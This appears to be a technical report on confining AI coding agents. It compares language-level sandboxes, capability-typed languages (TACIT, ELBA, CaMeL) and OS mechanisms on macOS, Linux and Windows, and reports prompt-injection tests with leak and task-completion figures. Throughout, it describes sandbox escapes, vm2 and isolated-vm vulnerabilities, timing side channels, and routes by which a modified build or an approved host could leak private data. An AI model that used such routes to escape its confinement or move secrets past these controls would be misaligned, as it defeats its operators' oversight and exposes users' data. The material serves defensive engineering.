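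Two Deno permissions effectively cancel the rest. A script allowed to start other programs can escape its limits, because Deno's restrictions don't apply to those programs. A script allowed to load native libraries can also escape, because a library can make system calls directly. Deno's developers advise treating either permission as full access. Even a script allowed to start only one trusted program can escape if it can also write to the folder that contains the program, because it can replace the program.

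tty5.dev's *I’m not a fan of Deno’s security model* calls the approach "fundamentally insecure and misleading". That seems too harsh for a script that has neither of these permissions, but it is fair for a repair agent, which can hardly work without starting other programs.

Deno also loads the modules named in a program's fixed import statements without checking permissions, even from a remote server. This is convenient for human programmers, but a model writing the program could put private data in a module's address, and Deno would send that data to the server when it requested the module. Developers can prevent this by allowing only modules that Deno has already downloaded.

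For stricter control, Deno can send every permission check to a separate process, called a broker, and shut down if the broker does not respond properly. This is close to Anderson's reference monitor. The broker receives the time and type of each request, and usually the resource requested, so it can keep a log outside the script's process. But the code that consults the broker still runs in the same process as the script, so an attacker who exploited a bug in V8 might bypass it. For untrusted code, Deno's developers recommend adding an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine.

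### Proxies in a shared environment

An agent framework often needs to run the model's script beside its own code and exchange objects with it. Node.js has a built-in module, vm, that gives a script its own global variables, but Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module "is not a security mechanism". The vm2 library is meant to add that security with proxies, which are objects that intercept every operation on another object. Each time the script uses one of the framework's objects, a proxy controls what happens.

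vm2 is hard to secure for the same reason as pysandbox. The script and the host share one environment, so vm2's proxies must cover every path between their objects. In 2023 vm2's creator, Patrik Simek, discontinued the project over an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and recommended the library isolated-vm instead. Many developers kept using vm2. In January 2026 Snyk, a security company, put its downloads at about 1.1 million a week, averaged over a year. By March maintainers were actively working on vm2 again, and the project carried a prominent warning that researchers would probably find new escapes.

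OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes a flaw in vm2 that let a script run commands on the host under version 25 of Node.js. vm2's maintainers fixed it in version 3.10.5, but that version still contained another flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) rates 10 out of 10 for severity. This second flaw let a script alter the host's own built-in objects through vm2's proxies. It dated back to version 3.9.6, before Simek gave up the project, and remained after the project was revived. Version 3.11.0 fixes it.

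vm2's time limit is unreliable too. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*, it covers only the initial call to the script and cannot cover code that V8 schedules to run afterwards. Stinner's problem with long C functions also recurs, because the limit can't interrupt a single huge memory request.

Enclave, a newer sandbox made for AI agents' code, has had similar flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026) reports that when a tool call failed, the script received an error object from the host, which it could use to take over the host. One of the pysandbox escapes also used an error report. Enclave's developers fixed the flaw, but a month later OSV's *CVE-2026-27597* (2026) recorded another escape.

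The maintainers of vm2 now suggest using it mainly for code from a relatively trusted source, and in combination with other layers of security. A model that reads strangers' bug reports is not a relatively trusted source, because a report could contain instructions that lead the model to write harmful code.

### Separate isolates

An isolate is an instance of V8 with its own memory for objects and its own copies of the built-ins. A script in one isolate has no references to objects in another, so it can't reach them by following references. The isolated-vm library lets a Node.js program create isolates that contain none of Node.js' libraries. When the host passes in a value, the library must copy it or provide a controlled link to it.

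That copying code failed in August 2026. Staicu (2026), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, reports in *GHSA-864f-rcv7-6rh4* that the code checked a value and later read it again without rechecking it, so a script could substitute a different value in between. The substitution corrupted the host's memory, and Staicu used it to take control of what the host process executed. The fault was in the C++ layer that isolated-vm adds around V8, and V8's own separation between isolates kept working. Versions 6.2.0 and 7.0.1 of isolated-vm fix the flaw by preventing any of the script's code from running during a copy.

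The isolated-vm library is popular with makers of agent software, and Staicu lists the automation platform n8n and the agent framework Mastra among its users. An attack from inside the sandbox worked only if the host had given the script a Reference, one of the library's own link objects. Staicu describes a Reference as the standard way to grant a sandbox anything, but the library's documentation had already warned developers not to give untrusted code these link objects, because attackers can usually use them to take over the process. The library also offers callbacks, which reach the script as plain functions and copy everything that passes through them. A host that passed in only callbacks would probably have avoided this attack.

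This is a much better record than vm2's. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Isolated-Vm package* lists two earlier flaws, from 2021 and 2022, and both also concerned the library's interface. However, isolated-vm is in maintenance mode, and its author considers a multi-process design necessary but has no plans for one. Isolates in one process can still crash together, because V8 cannot recover properly when memory runs out. The memory limit is only a guideline, and a determined attacker could use two or three times the limit before the library stops the script. The documentation therefore advises running isolated-vm in a separate process from anything important.

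### Frozen built-ins

Hardened JavaScript, also called SES (Secure ECMAScript), keeps trusted and untrusted code in one environment but makes the objects they share harmless. At start-up, the program freezes the built-in objects so no code can change them. It then loads untrusted modules into compartments. Each compartment has its own global variables, and a module can use only the functions the developer puts there. A script can still reach the shared array methods, but they give it no access to files or networks, and it cannot alter them to attack the host. This would prevent the kind of tampering behind vm2's most severe flaw.

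The speaker in a Conffab talk argues that the browser sandbox is designed for two parties, the user and the stranger whose program is running, while real applications mix code from many parties. Hardened JavaScript can give two modules on the same thread different permissions, which Deno and Node.js can't do. For example, a module that formats dates could get no permissions, and a module that posts comments could get only a function for posting them.

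The developer is responsible for every object passed into a compartment. If one of those objects gives access to a more powerful one, the module can use that one too. Some existing packages fail because they try to modify built-ins. Since compartments share a thread, a module that loops forever stops the whole program.

| Method | Code and settings that must be correct | What a script can do even if the separation works |
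|---|---|---|
| Proxies (vm2) | V8, and every proxy rule for every path between objects | Outlast the time limit, exhaust memory, crash the host |
| Separate isolates (isolated-vm) | V8, the C++ copying layer, and the host's choice of what to pass in | Crash the host process by exhausting memory |
| Frozen built-ins (Hardened JavaScript) | V8, the code that freezes the built-ins, and every object passed in | Loop forever, exhaust memory |

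All three depend on V8, which is far larger than Anderson's requirement allows. Hardened JavaScript and isolates at least reduce how much code beyond V8 has to be correct. A developer can also combine them by using compartments inside an isolate.

### Isolates at scale

Cloudflare has used isolates to separate its customers' code for eight years. Its Dynamic Workers feature lets a program start a new isolate to run code that a model has just written. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds and uses hundreds of megabytes. These are the vendor's round figures, but the container start-up time is consistent with Pydantic's measurement for Docker.

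Isolates start quickly enough that developers can discard each one after a single script, which improves security. Containers start slowly, so developers are tempted to reuse one for several tasks, and an attacker who compromises it in one task can then affect the next.

Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, and that isolates have a more complicated attack surface than virtual machines. The admission is credible because their company, Cloudflare, sells isolates. Cloudflare installs V8's security patches within hours and runs a second sandbox around the first. It also separates customers by assessed risk, restricts access to regions of memory with a processor feature, and scans code for malicious patterns. A developer who installs isolated-vm on a laptop gets none of these protections.

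Isolates in one process are also exposed to timing side channels, through which code can obtain secrets by measuring how long operations take. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small fast memory, that change the speed of later reads. In Spectre attacks, a script uses these timing differences to infer data elsewhere in its process, possibly in another isolate, even if V8 has no bugs. The script needs a precise clock, and a second thread that counts continuously can serve as one. According to *Sandboxing JavaScript Code*, Cloudflare disallows timers and multithreading, can move isolates into separate processes, and periodically shuffles memory. These measures make the attack harder but don't remove its cause, so a developer should also keep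 secrets out of any process that runs an agent's scripts.

The host controls what each Dynamic Worker can reach. It can block the network completely, or inspect and change each outgoing request. It can also add a password to a request after it leaves the isolate, so the script never has the password. Varda and colleagues prefer to give the script a few purpose-built functions instead of filtered web access. A filter has to interpret every header and parameter correctly to determine what a request will do, whereas a function for posting to one chat room can only post to that room. Such a function would also have helped in the Cowork attack, which went through an approved domain.

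### What the repair agent could run this way

Isolates suit the short glue code that connects an agent's tools. The repair agent's model could write a script that reads 200 bug reports, picks out those that mention the same error and returns five lines of text. A script could even edit the repository. One of Cloudflare's libraries gives scripts a virtual file system with functions for searching, comparing and replacing text, and by default it undoes a whole batch of writes if one fails.

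For such scripts, the host can nearly meet the four requirements. It can block the network, supply file functions that accept only paths in the repository, and record each call in a log outside the isolate. It can stop a runaway script by killing the process that contains it. As with Monty, the private-data requirement is the least well met, because the script's result goes back to the model.

Most of the agent's other work relies on native programs and libraries, such as Git, compilers, the Python interpreter and GPU libraries, which cannot run unmodified in a V8 isolate. Some tests of a pure JavaScript library might run in one, but many test suites start other programs or load native add-ons. *NatiSand*, a research project on JavaScript runtimes, points out that Node.js, Deno and a third runtime, Bun, do not isolate the native programs and libraries they execute. It uses the Linux kernel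 to restrict their access to files, the network and other processes. The operating system needs to confine the repair agent's test suite in a similar way, whichever runtime launches it.

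## Languages that reject forbidden actions before a program runs

An operating-system sandbox can stop an agent from opening a file or contacting a server, but it doesn't track whether data from the file is sent to the server. Suppose the repair agent needs a private crash log to find a bug, and a cloud-hosted model selects the agent's next action. The sandbox has to permit both reading the log and calling the model, so it also permits sending the log to the model's provider.

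A rule such as "the agent may summarise this log but not send it anywhere" is an information-flow policy. Some programming languages can express such a rule in their types, so the compiler can reject a program that breaks it.

### Types that record side effects

A type describes a value, such as a number or a piece of text. A type checker, usually part of the compiler, rejects programs that misuse values, for example by multiplying two names. It covers every input and every path through the program, including paths that no test would reach, so it can guarantee that an accepted program won't misuse values in these ways.

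In most languages, a function's type describes only its inputs and outputs. A function that counts the words in a text and a function that also posts the text to a website can both have the type "text to number". An effect type also records what the function may do, such as write to a disk or use the network. A function with no such side effects is pure. If the agent's code can work on the crash log only by passing a pure function to trusted code, it can count, search or reformat the log but cannot send it anywhere.

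### How TACIT works

TACIT applies this idea to agents. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "safety harness". Instead of calling tools directly, the agent writes short programs in Scala, the language Martin Odersky created, and TACIT runs only those that compile. The agent itself can be written in any language because it connects to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools.

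TACIT relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3 that records in a value's type which capabilities the value holds. For example, a function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns nothing useful. The capture set, shown in braces, must include every capability that the function could use, and may include some that it never uses. The type `String -> Unit`, with no capture set, describes a pure function.

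The owner lists the paths that hold private files. When a program reads one of these files, it receives the text in a sealed wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the contents and seals the result again, and it accepts only pure functions. The compiler accepts this program, which measures the length of the crash log:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/repo") {
  val log = readClassified("private/crash.log")
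  val size = log.map(text => text.length)
  println(size)
}
```

The agent sees only a row of asterisks when the program prints the result, while the user sees the number in a separate output that the agent can't read. The next program tries to copy the log to an ordinary file:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/repo") {
  val log = readClassified("private/crash.log")
  val copy = access("public/copy.txt")
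  log.map(text => copy.write(text))
}
```

The function passed to `map` uses `copy`, so its type is `String ->{copy} Unit`. Since `map` requires a pure function, the compiler reports a type error and the program never starts. Printing the text inside `map` fails too, because TACIT's print function requires its own capability.

A pure function can't summarise a log in plain English, so TACIT provides a second model that the owner trusts, typically one running locally. This model accepts sealed text and returns a sealed summary, which the program can show to the user or save in another private file. The cloud model never receives the log or the summary. But the owner must make sure the second model keeps nothing between requests, because the compiler can't check that.

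In both programs, `requestFileSystem` grants access to one folder until the block in braces ends. TACIT checks paths while the program runs and refuses any outside the folder. The compiler rejects code that would keep the access after the block ends, for example by returning a function that opens a file later. That function's type would have to include a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. Access to commands and network hosts works the same way, with a list of approved names for each.

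A program could defeat all of this if it could hide a capability from the compiler. Ordinary Scala allows that through unchecked casts, which make the compiler treat a value as a different type, and through reflection, Scala's counterpart to Python's introspection. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a subset of the language that forbids both, as well as annotations and library features that switch off checks. A program in safe mode can use outside library code only if that code also compiles in safe mode or a person has marked it as safe.

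Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* announced the new safe mode as an experimental feature. Before that, according to the project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, TACIT searched programs for forbidden patterns, an approach similar to the blocklist that failed in Semantic Kernel. The current version of TACIT still does this search but also turns on the compiler's safe mode by default.

### Testing TACIT

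Odersky's team tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of API keys and private documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks, for 120 trials. In 11 further trials, the user asked directly for the secrets or posed as someone entitled to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets sealed and once with them in plain text.

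Neither agent's output contained a secret when the secrets were sealed. When the secrets were in plain text, Sonnet leaked them in 2 trials (1.5%) and MiniMax in 11 (8.4%). Only three of these leaks came from injections, all with MiniMax, so the experiment is weak evidence about injections. It is better evidence about malicious users, who got secrets from MiniMax in 8 of 11 attempts. The 131 trials without a leak can't rule out rare failures, but the case for TACIT rests mainly on the compiler's rules.

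Sealing the secrets did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with sealed secrets and 83.3% with unsealed ones. MiniMax completed 90.0% with sealed secrets and 88.3% with unsealed ones. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's 83.3% may be an artefact, since it often ran out of time in those runs and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

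They also tested whether writing Scala makes agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs failed to compile on the first attempt, and those usually compiled after one or two more. But the functions in this test, such as one for cancelling a reservation, list no capabilities in their published signatures, so the test mostly measures whether models can write Scala.

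SWE-bench Lite is more relevant to the repair agent because it consists of 300 real software bugs, which the agent tried to fix using TACIT's file and command capabilities. MiniMax fixed 41.7% of them with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs. That is a small drop, but the researchers tested only one model.

### Typed scaffolding in Haskell

TACIT checks the agent's programs but not the scaffolding around them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) proposes writing both in the same typed language. Its library, ELBA, uses Haskell, in which a function's type shows whether it has side effects.

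The scaffolding calls an ordinary function named `agent` with a prompt and a list of functions the model may use. The surrounding program determines what type of result the call must return. ELBA asks the model for a Haskell expression of that type, checks it, and either runs it or sends the type error back for another try. If the program expects a whole number, the model's code can only calculate one. An expression that first deletes some files has the wrong type, so ELBA rejects it.

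One example is an agent that compiles bibliographies under the rule that every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The developer enforces this with two types:

- `Trusted Bib` is a bibliography entry that the agent's code can't create or alter. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP returns one, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts nothing else.
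- `BibIO` is an effect type that permits searching DBLP, fetching an entry and adding it to the file. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different effect type, so the agent can't use it here.

The agent can still sort entries by year or pick out one conference, but it can't make up a paper. In a test with 100 topics, ELBA's bibliographies had no false details in 925 citations, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The ordinary agent wrote its citations itself, so any tool that copies records from DBLP would probably have removed most of those errors. The types also guarantee that the agent can't bypass the tool.

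The model's code can call `agent` again, for example to look at a search result before deciding what to do next. The new call must fit the type of the surrounding program, so a subagent can have tighter limits than its parent but not looser ones.

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents doesn't weaken the language's guarantees. A program's traces are the sequences of visible tool calls it can make. If the traces of every ordinary program of some type satisfy a property *P*, then so do the traces of programs of that type with agent calls. To prove this, the researchers replace each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the answer's type, and runs the answer or returns nothing. They show by induction on the depth of nested calls that the replacement doesn't change the traces. The resulting program is ordinary, so its traces satisfy *P*, and therefore the original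 program's traces do too. The proof assumes that the language's own guarantees hold, but it assumes nothing about the model's behaviour.

ELBA can also restrict access to files. Its functions for reading and writing accept only a `Path`, a capability for a particular folder or file, and reject ordinary text. A stricter type like this could have prevented the file-copying flaw in Semantic Kernel. ELBA still has to follow links and check the final location while the program runs.

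ELBA also enforces its information-flow rules at run time, using an existing Haskell library called LIO. LIO attaches a label to each running computation and updates it whenever the computation reads something. If the computation reads a stranger's web page, the label records that the page may have influenced the computation, and LIO then refuses any write that requires a more trustworthy source. An agent can avoid this restriction by having a subagent read the page and return a sealed result.

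### CaMeL and the problem of lost labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, also tracks labels at run time. It uses two models and a custom interpreter for a restricted form of Python:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program before anything has read untrusted data.
2. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from untrusted data when the program needs it.
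3. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks this against a policy before each tool call.

A malicious bug report can't add steps to a program that already exists. But the planning model also can't change its approach after reading the report, which a repair agent often has to do because the report determines which files matter. TACIT and ELBA let the model alternate between reading and acting.

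Odersky and colleagues object that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. If the agent prints a private summary and the user asks a follow-up question, the interpreter can no longer track which words in the model's answer came from the summary. The objection mainly concerns conversations with several turns, because CaMeL's planning model receives no untrusted data while it writes the first program. In TACIT, the private text stays sealed from one turn to the next, so the agent's model never receives it.

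ELBA labels the model's whole computation instead of individual words. Everything the model produces after reading a private or untrusted text then counts as influenced by that text. This catches all of the text's influence, but it is overcautious, because most of what the model writes afterwards may have nothing to do with the text.

Zhou's team compared ELBA with CaMeL on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

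| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

ELBA completed more tasks than the other system when each ran with its own policies, but both lost much of their usefulness. ELBA also took about three times as long because it calls the model repeatedly. The policies differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the programming language.

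Every model resisted all of the benchmark's attacks without policies, so the researchers simulated successful injections by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's. ELBA's policies stopped all 735 simulated attacks on each model. Without the policies, 16% to 42% succeeded, depending on the model. The policies also blocked legitimate work and reduced task completion under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

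TACIT compares less favourably with CaMeL on task completion than its developers suggest. They ran TACIT on four groups of AgentDojo tasks and describe the results as comparable to CaMeL's published figures. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL did better in all four groups, completing 81% of office tasks against TACIT's 53%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were mixed, and CaMeL failed almost every travel task.

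Both systems stopped nearly every attack. The only success recorded against TACIT was a scoring error, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. The compiler may not have stopped these attacks, because the published signatures of functions such as the one for sending money list no capabilities. TACIT had sealed most of the injected text so the agent never saw it, and that may have been enough to stop them.

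### What the compiler cannot rule out

TACIT's trusted computing base includes the Scala compiler, the runtime, TACIT's own library and any other library code marked as safe. Machine-checked proofs exist for the core of capture checking, but not yet for safe mode. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable", and the notes for a release candidate of Scala 3.8.4 already list fixes to safe mode's checks. *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* (Biały and Warchoł, 2026) mentions contest material in which people used frontier AI to find exploits against TACIT. If the compiler wrongly accepts a program, it runs with the authority of TACIT's process, so an operating-system sandbox is still necessary as a second layer.

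The largest gap for the repair agent is external commands, since Scala's rules don't apply to other programs. Odersky and colleagues recommend approving only specific safe commands and give sbt, Scala's build tool, as an example. But sbt runs code from the project's build files, which the repair agent can edit. A modified build could read the private crash log and print it as ordinary text, which TACIT would return to the agent. Almost any command that runs tests carries the same risk.

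TACIT can also send sealed data to an approved network host, so that an agent can use a password it can't read. This could allow the same kind of leak as the Cowork attack, because the compiler doesn't check whose account on that host receives the data. The wrapper also doesn't protect private files from damage. Unless the owner turns such writes off, an agent can seal any text and write it over a private file, such as the list of keys that allow login to the machine.

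Odersky and colleagues exclude timing side channels from their guarantee, so an agent could still learn about a secret from how long a pure function takes to run. TACIT's time limit is off by default and can't interrupt a loop that only calculates, so stopping a program reliably requires a separate process, as it does with Monty.

Finally, an agent can still do harm while following the rules. ELBA's bibliography agent can cite a real paper that has nothing to do with the topic. In TACIT, a malicious document could mislead the trusted model into writing a false summary, which the agent can't check because it can't read the document or the summary. Classifying more files makes this problem worse and gives the agent less information to work with. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction* warns that agents lose much of their usefulness if the owner classifies too much.

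### Why Python and TypeScript types are not enough

Function types in Python and TypeScript, such as TypeScript's `(text: string) => number`, don't record side effects. Programmers can override TypeScript's checks with a cast, and Python doesn't check most type annotations when it runs a program. Banning casts and requiring annotations would catch more mistakes, but the types still wouldn't distinguish a pure function from one that leaks data.

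CaMeL's developers avoided this problem by tracking data at run time. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on defending companies against prompt injection, argues that even their restricted Python makes strong guarantees difficult because of dynamic typing, reflection and the use of exceptions to control what runs next. It recommends a new language designed for security. Odersky and colleagues reply that a new language would need a lot of investment, and that models learn from code people have already written.

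A developer who wants to keep Python or JavaScript could get part of the benefit from the sandboxes in the previous sections. The host could start a Monty script or an isolate with no granted functions, pass it the private log, and seal whatever it returns. Like a pure function, the script would have no way to send the log anywhere. But it could use only what the host copied in from the surrounding program, and the host would have to manage the sealed results itself. TACIT's compiler lets a function use any surrounding value that holds no capabilities, which makes longer programs much easier to write.

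TACIT requires expertise that few teams have. Its shared library is only about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more, but whoever writes the library must understand capture checking. A mistake in the library could undermine every program that uses it. The agent's owner also has to turn off its built-in file, shell and network tools, because the compiler cannot check what the agent does with them.

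## Confining an agent on macOS, Linux and Windows

The kernel can apply a rule such as "write only in this repository and use no network" to every program that the repair agent starts, whatever its language. macOS, Linux and Windows can all enforce this rule, but each needs its own implementation, and the results aren't equally strong. Sakkinen, who develops the landstrip sandbox, uses one policy format on all three systems but different mechanisms to enforce it. Sakkinen says the Windows version was "quite rotten" until recently.

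### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the part of macOS that restricts individual processes. A developer writes a profile, which lists the operations to allow or deny, and uses a program called `sandbox-exec` to start a command under it. A simplified profile for the repair agent looks like this:

```scheme
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process*)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/repo"))
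(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/repo/.git"))
(deny network*)
```

Under this profile, a command can start other programs and read any file, but it can write only in the repository. Even there it can't change the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history and settings. Child processes inherit the profile and can't remove it.

Seatbelt can't filter connections by domain name. To allow particular websites, Claude Code uses a profile that blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and forwards only requests for hostnames on an approved list. Tools that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect.

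A confined process might also act through another program. Some macOS services can start programs outside the sandbox, so Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets commands contact only the services that developer tools need. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another. A developer can allow them, for example to let commands open a browser, but Anthropic warns that this "removes code-execution isolation".

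Apple's manual page for `sandbox-exec` marks the command as deprecated and directs developers to App Sandbox. But App Sandbox takes its permissions from a signed application, so it doesn't suit shell commands whose permitted folder changes with each project. Agent developers have kept using Seatbelt, the sandbox that `sandbox-exec` applies, and *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) reports that the experimental macOS version of Microsoft's new agent sandbox uses it too. The deprecation doesn't weaken the kernel's checks today, but Apple publishes no full reference for the language used to write Seatbelt rules and could remove the command in any update. Developers should test the sandbox after each macOS update and make the agent refuse to run commands if the test fails.

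### Bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock on Linux

On Linux, developers usually combine several kernel features. Claude Code and Zed use bubblewrap, a tool based on namespaces. A namespace gives a process and its children their own version of a system resource, such as the folder tree or the network. For the repair agent, bubblewrap would build a folder tree in which only the repository is writable, then start the command in a network namespace with no connections.

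Bubblewrap builds this tree before the command starts, which makes some rules weaker than on macOS. For example, the sandbox runtime, Anthropic's sandbox published as a separate package, protects sensitive files inside the project, such as Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). According to Anthropic, macOS checks these rules at each write, so they also cover a repository that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected paths once, at launch, so it reliably covers the top of the project folder but not anything created later.

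Claude Code's sandbox restricts access to local servers more tightly on Linux than on macOS. On Linux, each sandboxed command gets its own `localhost`, the address a machine uses for itself, so it can't connect directly to the developer's other programs. On macOS, a developer who allows local connections lets the agent reach every service on the machine, perhaps including a debugger that could act for the agent outside the sandbox.

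Programs in a network namespace can still communicate with others on the same machine through Unix sockets, many of which appear as files. Access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives a command control of the host. Seccomp, which filters system calls by their type and simple arguments, can stop a process from creating Unix sockets. It can't enforce "write only in this folder", because a filter receives the memory address of a path and can't read the path itself. In Claude Code, the seccomp filter is an optional extra, and without it the sandbox doesn't block Unix sockets.

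Landlock lets a program give up some of its own access to files, and child processes inherit the limits. It needs neither administrator rights nor namespaces. Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13, in 2021, and gained rules for TCP ports in version 6.7, so on older kernels another mechanism has to block the network. Its rules can only grant access, so it is awkward to protect `.git` inside a writable repository. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, a third-party guide to a later version, describes bubblewrap as the main tool and Landlock as a fallback.

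A fallback is useful because bubblewrap doesn't work everywhere. It requires the kernel to let ordinary users create namespaces, which Ubuntu has restricted since version 23.10 because attackers have repeatedly exploited that feature. Zed's *Sandboxing* says Ubuntu includes an exception for bubblewrap from version 25.04, but users of earlier affected versions may have to install one. Bubblewrap also fails in many containers because it can't create a fresh view of running processes. Claude Code has a mode that avoids this problem, but Anthropic says it "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only when the container already provides enough isolation.

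### Restricted tokens and AppContainer on Windows

Windows controls access to files mainly through access-control lists (ACLs), which list the identities that may read, change or run each file or folder. When a process tries to open a file, Windows compares the file's ACL with the process's token, which records its account and groups. When an agent starts a command, the command normally runs with the developer's own token.

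Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI rejected three existing Windows features:

- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop, but Codex needs the developer's actual files and tools. It is also missing from the Home edition of Windows.
- Integrity levels rank processes by how far Windows trusts them. Marking the repository as writable at a low level would open it to every low-level process on the machine, and not just to Codex.
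- AppContainer gives an application almost no access at first, and the developer then grants permissions one by one. Wiesen thought this unsuitable for an agent that might need any shell, compiler or package manager.

OpenAI's first version used a write-restricted token instead. When a process with such a token tries to write, Windows checks that the process's account has permission and that at least one identity on a second list inside the token does too. OpenAI created an identity for this list and gave it permission to write in the repository, except in `.git` and the folders that hold Codex's settings. The list also includes Everyone, a built-in group, so a folder that every account can write to presumably stays writable unless OpenAI blocks it in another way.

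The first version had weak network limits. Windows Firewall can't apply a rule to an invented identity on a token, so OpenAI used environment variables that sent common tools' traffic to a dead address. A program that opened its own connection could ignore the variables, and Wiesen calls this protection "advisory".

The current version needs an administrator's approval once, at setup, to create two extra Windows accounts. Codex uses one of them for commands that should stay offline, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. OpenAI prefers this version but keeps the earlier design as a fallback, so two people using Codex on Windows with the same policy can have very different network protection.

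Windows users can't normally read each other's home folders, so separate accounts could also have protected private files. But OpenAI wanted commands to read whatever the developer can read, so the setup program gives the new accounts permission to read the developer's files. OpenAI later gave the newer version an option to restrict reads. The older version can't enforce such a limit and won't run when one is set.

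AppContainer has been more useful for agents than Wiesen expected. Microsoft's *Sandboxing Python with Win32 App Isolation* (2024) describes an unmodified Python interpreter running in an AppContainer. Windows blocked its network access and asked the user for permission before it could open a file outside its permitted folders, even when a script bypassed Python's file functions. However, someone had to package the script's modules with the interpreter or grant access to them, which supports Wiesen's objection.

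Microsoft now offers developers an easier way to use AppContainer. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which take a list of permitted files and network destinations and choose a Windows mechanism to enforce it. GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, already uses MXC. Its default container on Windows is based on AppContainer. Windows Firewall can apply a rule to an AppContainer's identity, so MXC doesn't need the separate accounts that OpenAI had to create.

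On Windows alone, MXC can enforce the same policy in three ways. Holmwood found that it uses a new Windows function if it is available. Otherwise, in some builds, it uses a broker that handles each request for a file. If neither is available, it edits the ACLs of the developer's real files and undoes the changes afterwards, which requires a lot of clean-up code in case the process crashes.

In June 2026, MXC's documentation said that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11 that October. General availability doesn't make every container type a security boundary, so developers should check what Microsoft promises for the one they use. According to an entry on Navigara, a site that indexes code changes, Codex began to accept MXC in August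 2026. The entry calls OpenAI's own two designs "legacy".

### Linux inside Windows

Claude Code and Zed have no sandbox for native Windows commands. Instead, they use bubblewrap inside Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), whose second version runs a real Linux kernel in a lightweight virtual machine. A project that needs Windows compilers or libraries can't be tested this way.

The link between WSL and Windows also creates weaknesses. Linux programs reach files on the Windows drive through a connection similar to a network drive, so Zed can't guarantee that a path the user approved will keep referring to the same folder. Its developers couldn't exploit this in tests, but they found no documentation that rules it out. Keeping the repository in WSL's own file system avoids the problem. Commands in WSL can also start Windows programs, which run outside the Linux sandbox. In Claude Code, only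 the optional seccomp filter prevents this.

### How the products use these mechanisms

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the processes they start, once the user turns it on | Every command and the processes it starts | Terminal commands; host limits for the web-fetching tool |
| Default reads | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer | Most of the file system |
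| Default writes | Project and temporary folders, except protected settings | Project folder, except Git data and Codex's settings | Project and temporary folders, except Git data |
| Default network access | Only hosts that the user or auto mode's checker approves | None | None until the user approves it |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | OpenAI's sandbox or MXC | No sandbox; uses WSL |
| If the preferred sandbox is unavailable | Runs commands unconfined, unless a setting makes it exit | On Windows, has a weaker sandbox as a fallback | May run commands unconfined, with a warning |

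Running commands unconfined when the sandbox can't start is convenient but a poor default for a safety control. A missing package can leave the agent with no sandbox at all, and nobody may be watching for a warning during an overnight run. Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting makes the program exit if the sandbox can't start.

All three products let commands read most of the computer by default, so only the network limit keeps the repair agent's tests from leaking the developer's cloud passwords. Claude Code lets the user block access to chosen files. It can also give commands a placeholder instead of a password, and the proxy inserts the real password into requests to approved hosts. On macOS, placeholders work only for passwords in environment variables, and Claude Code blocks password files completely.

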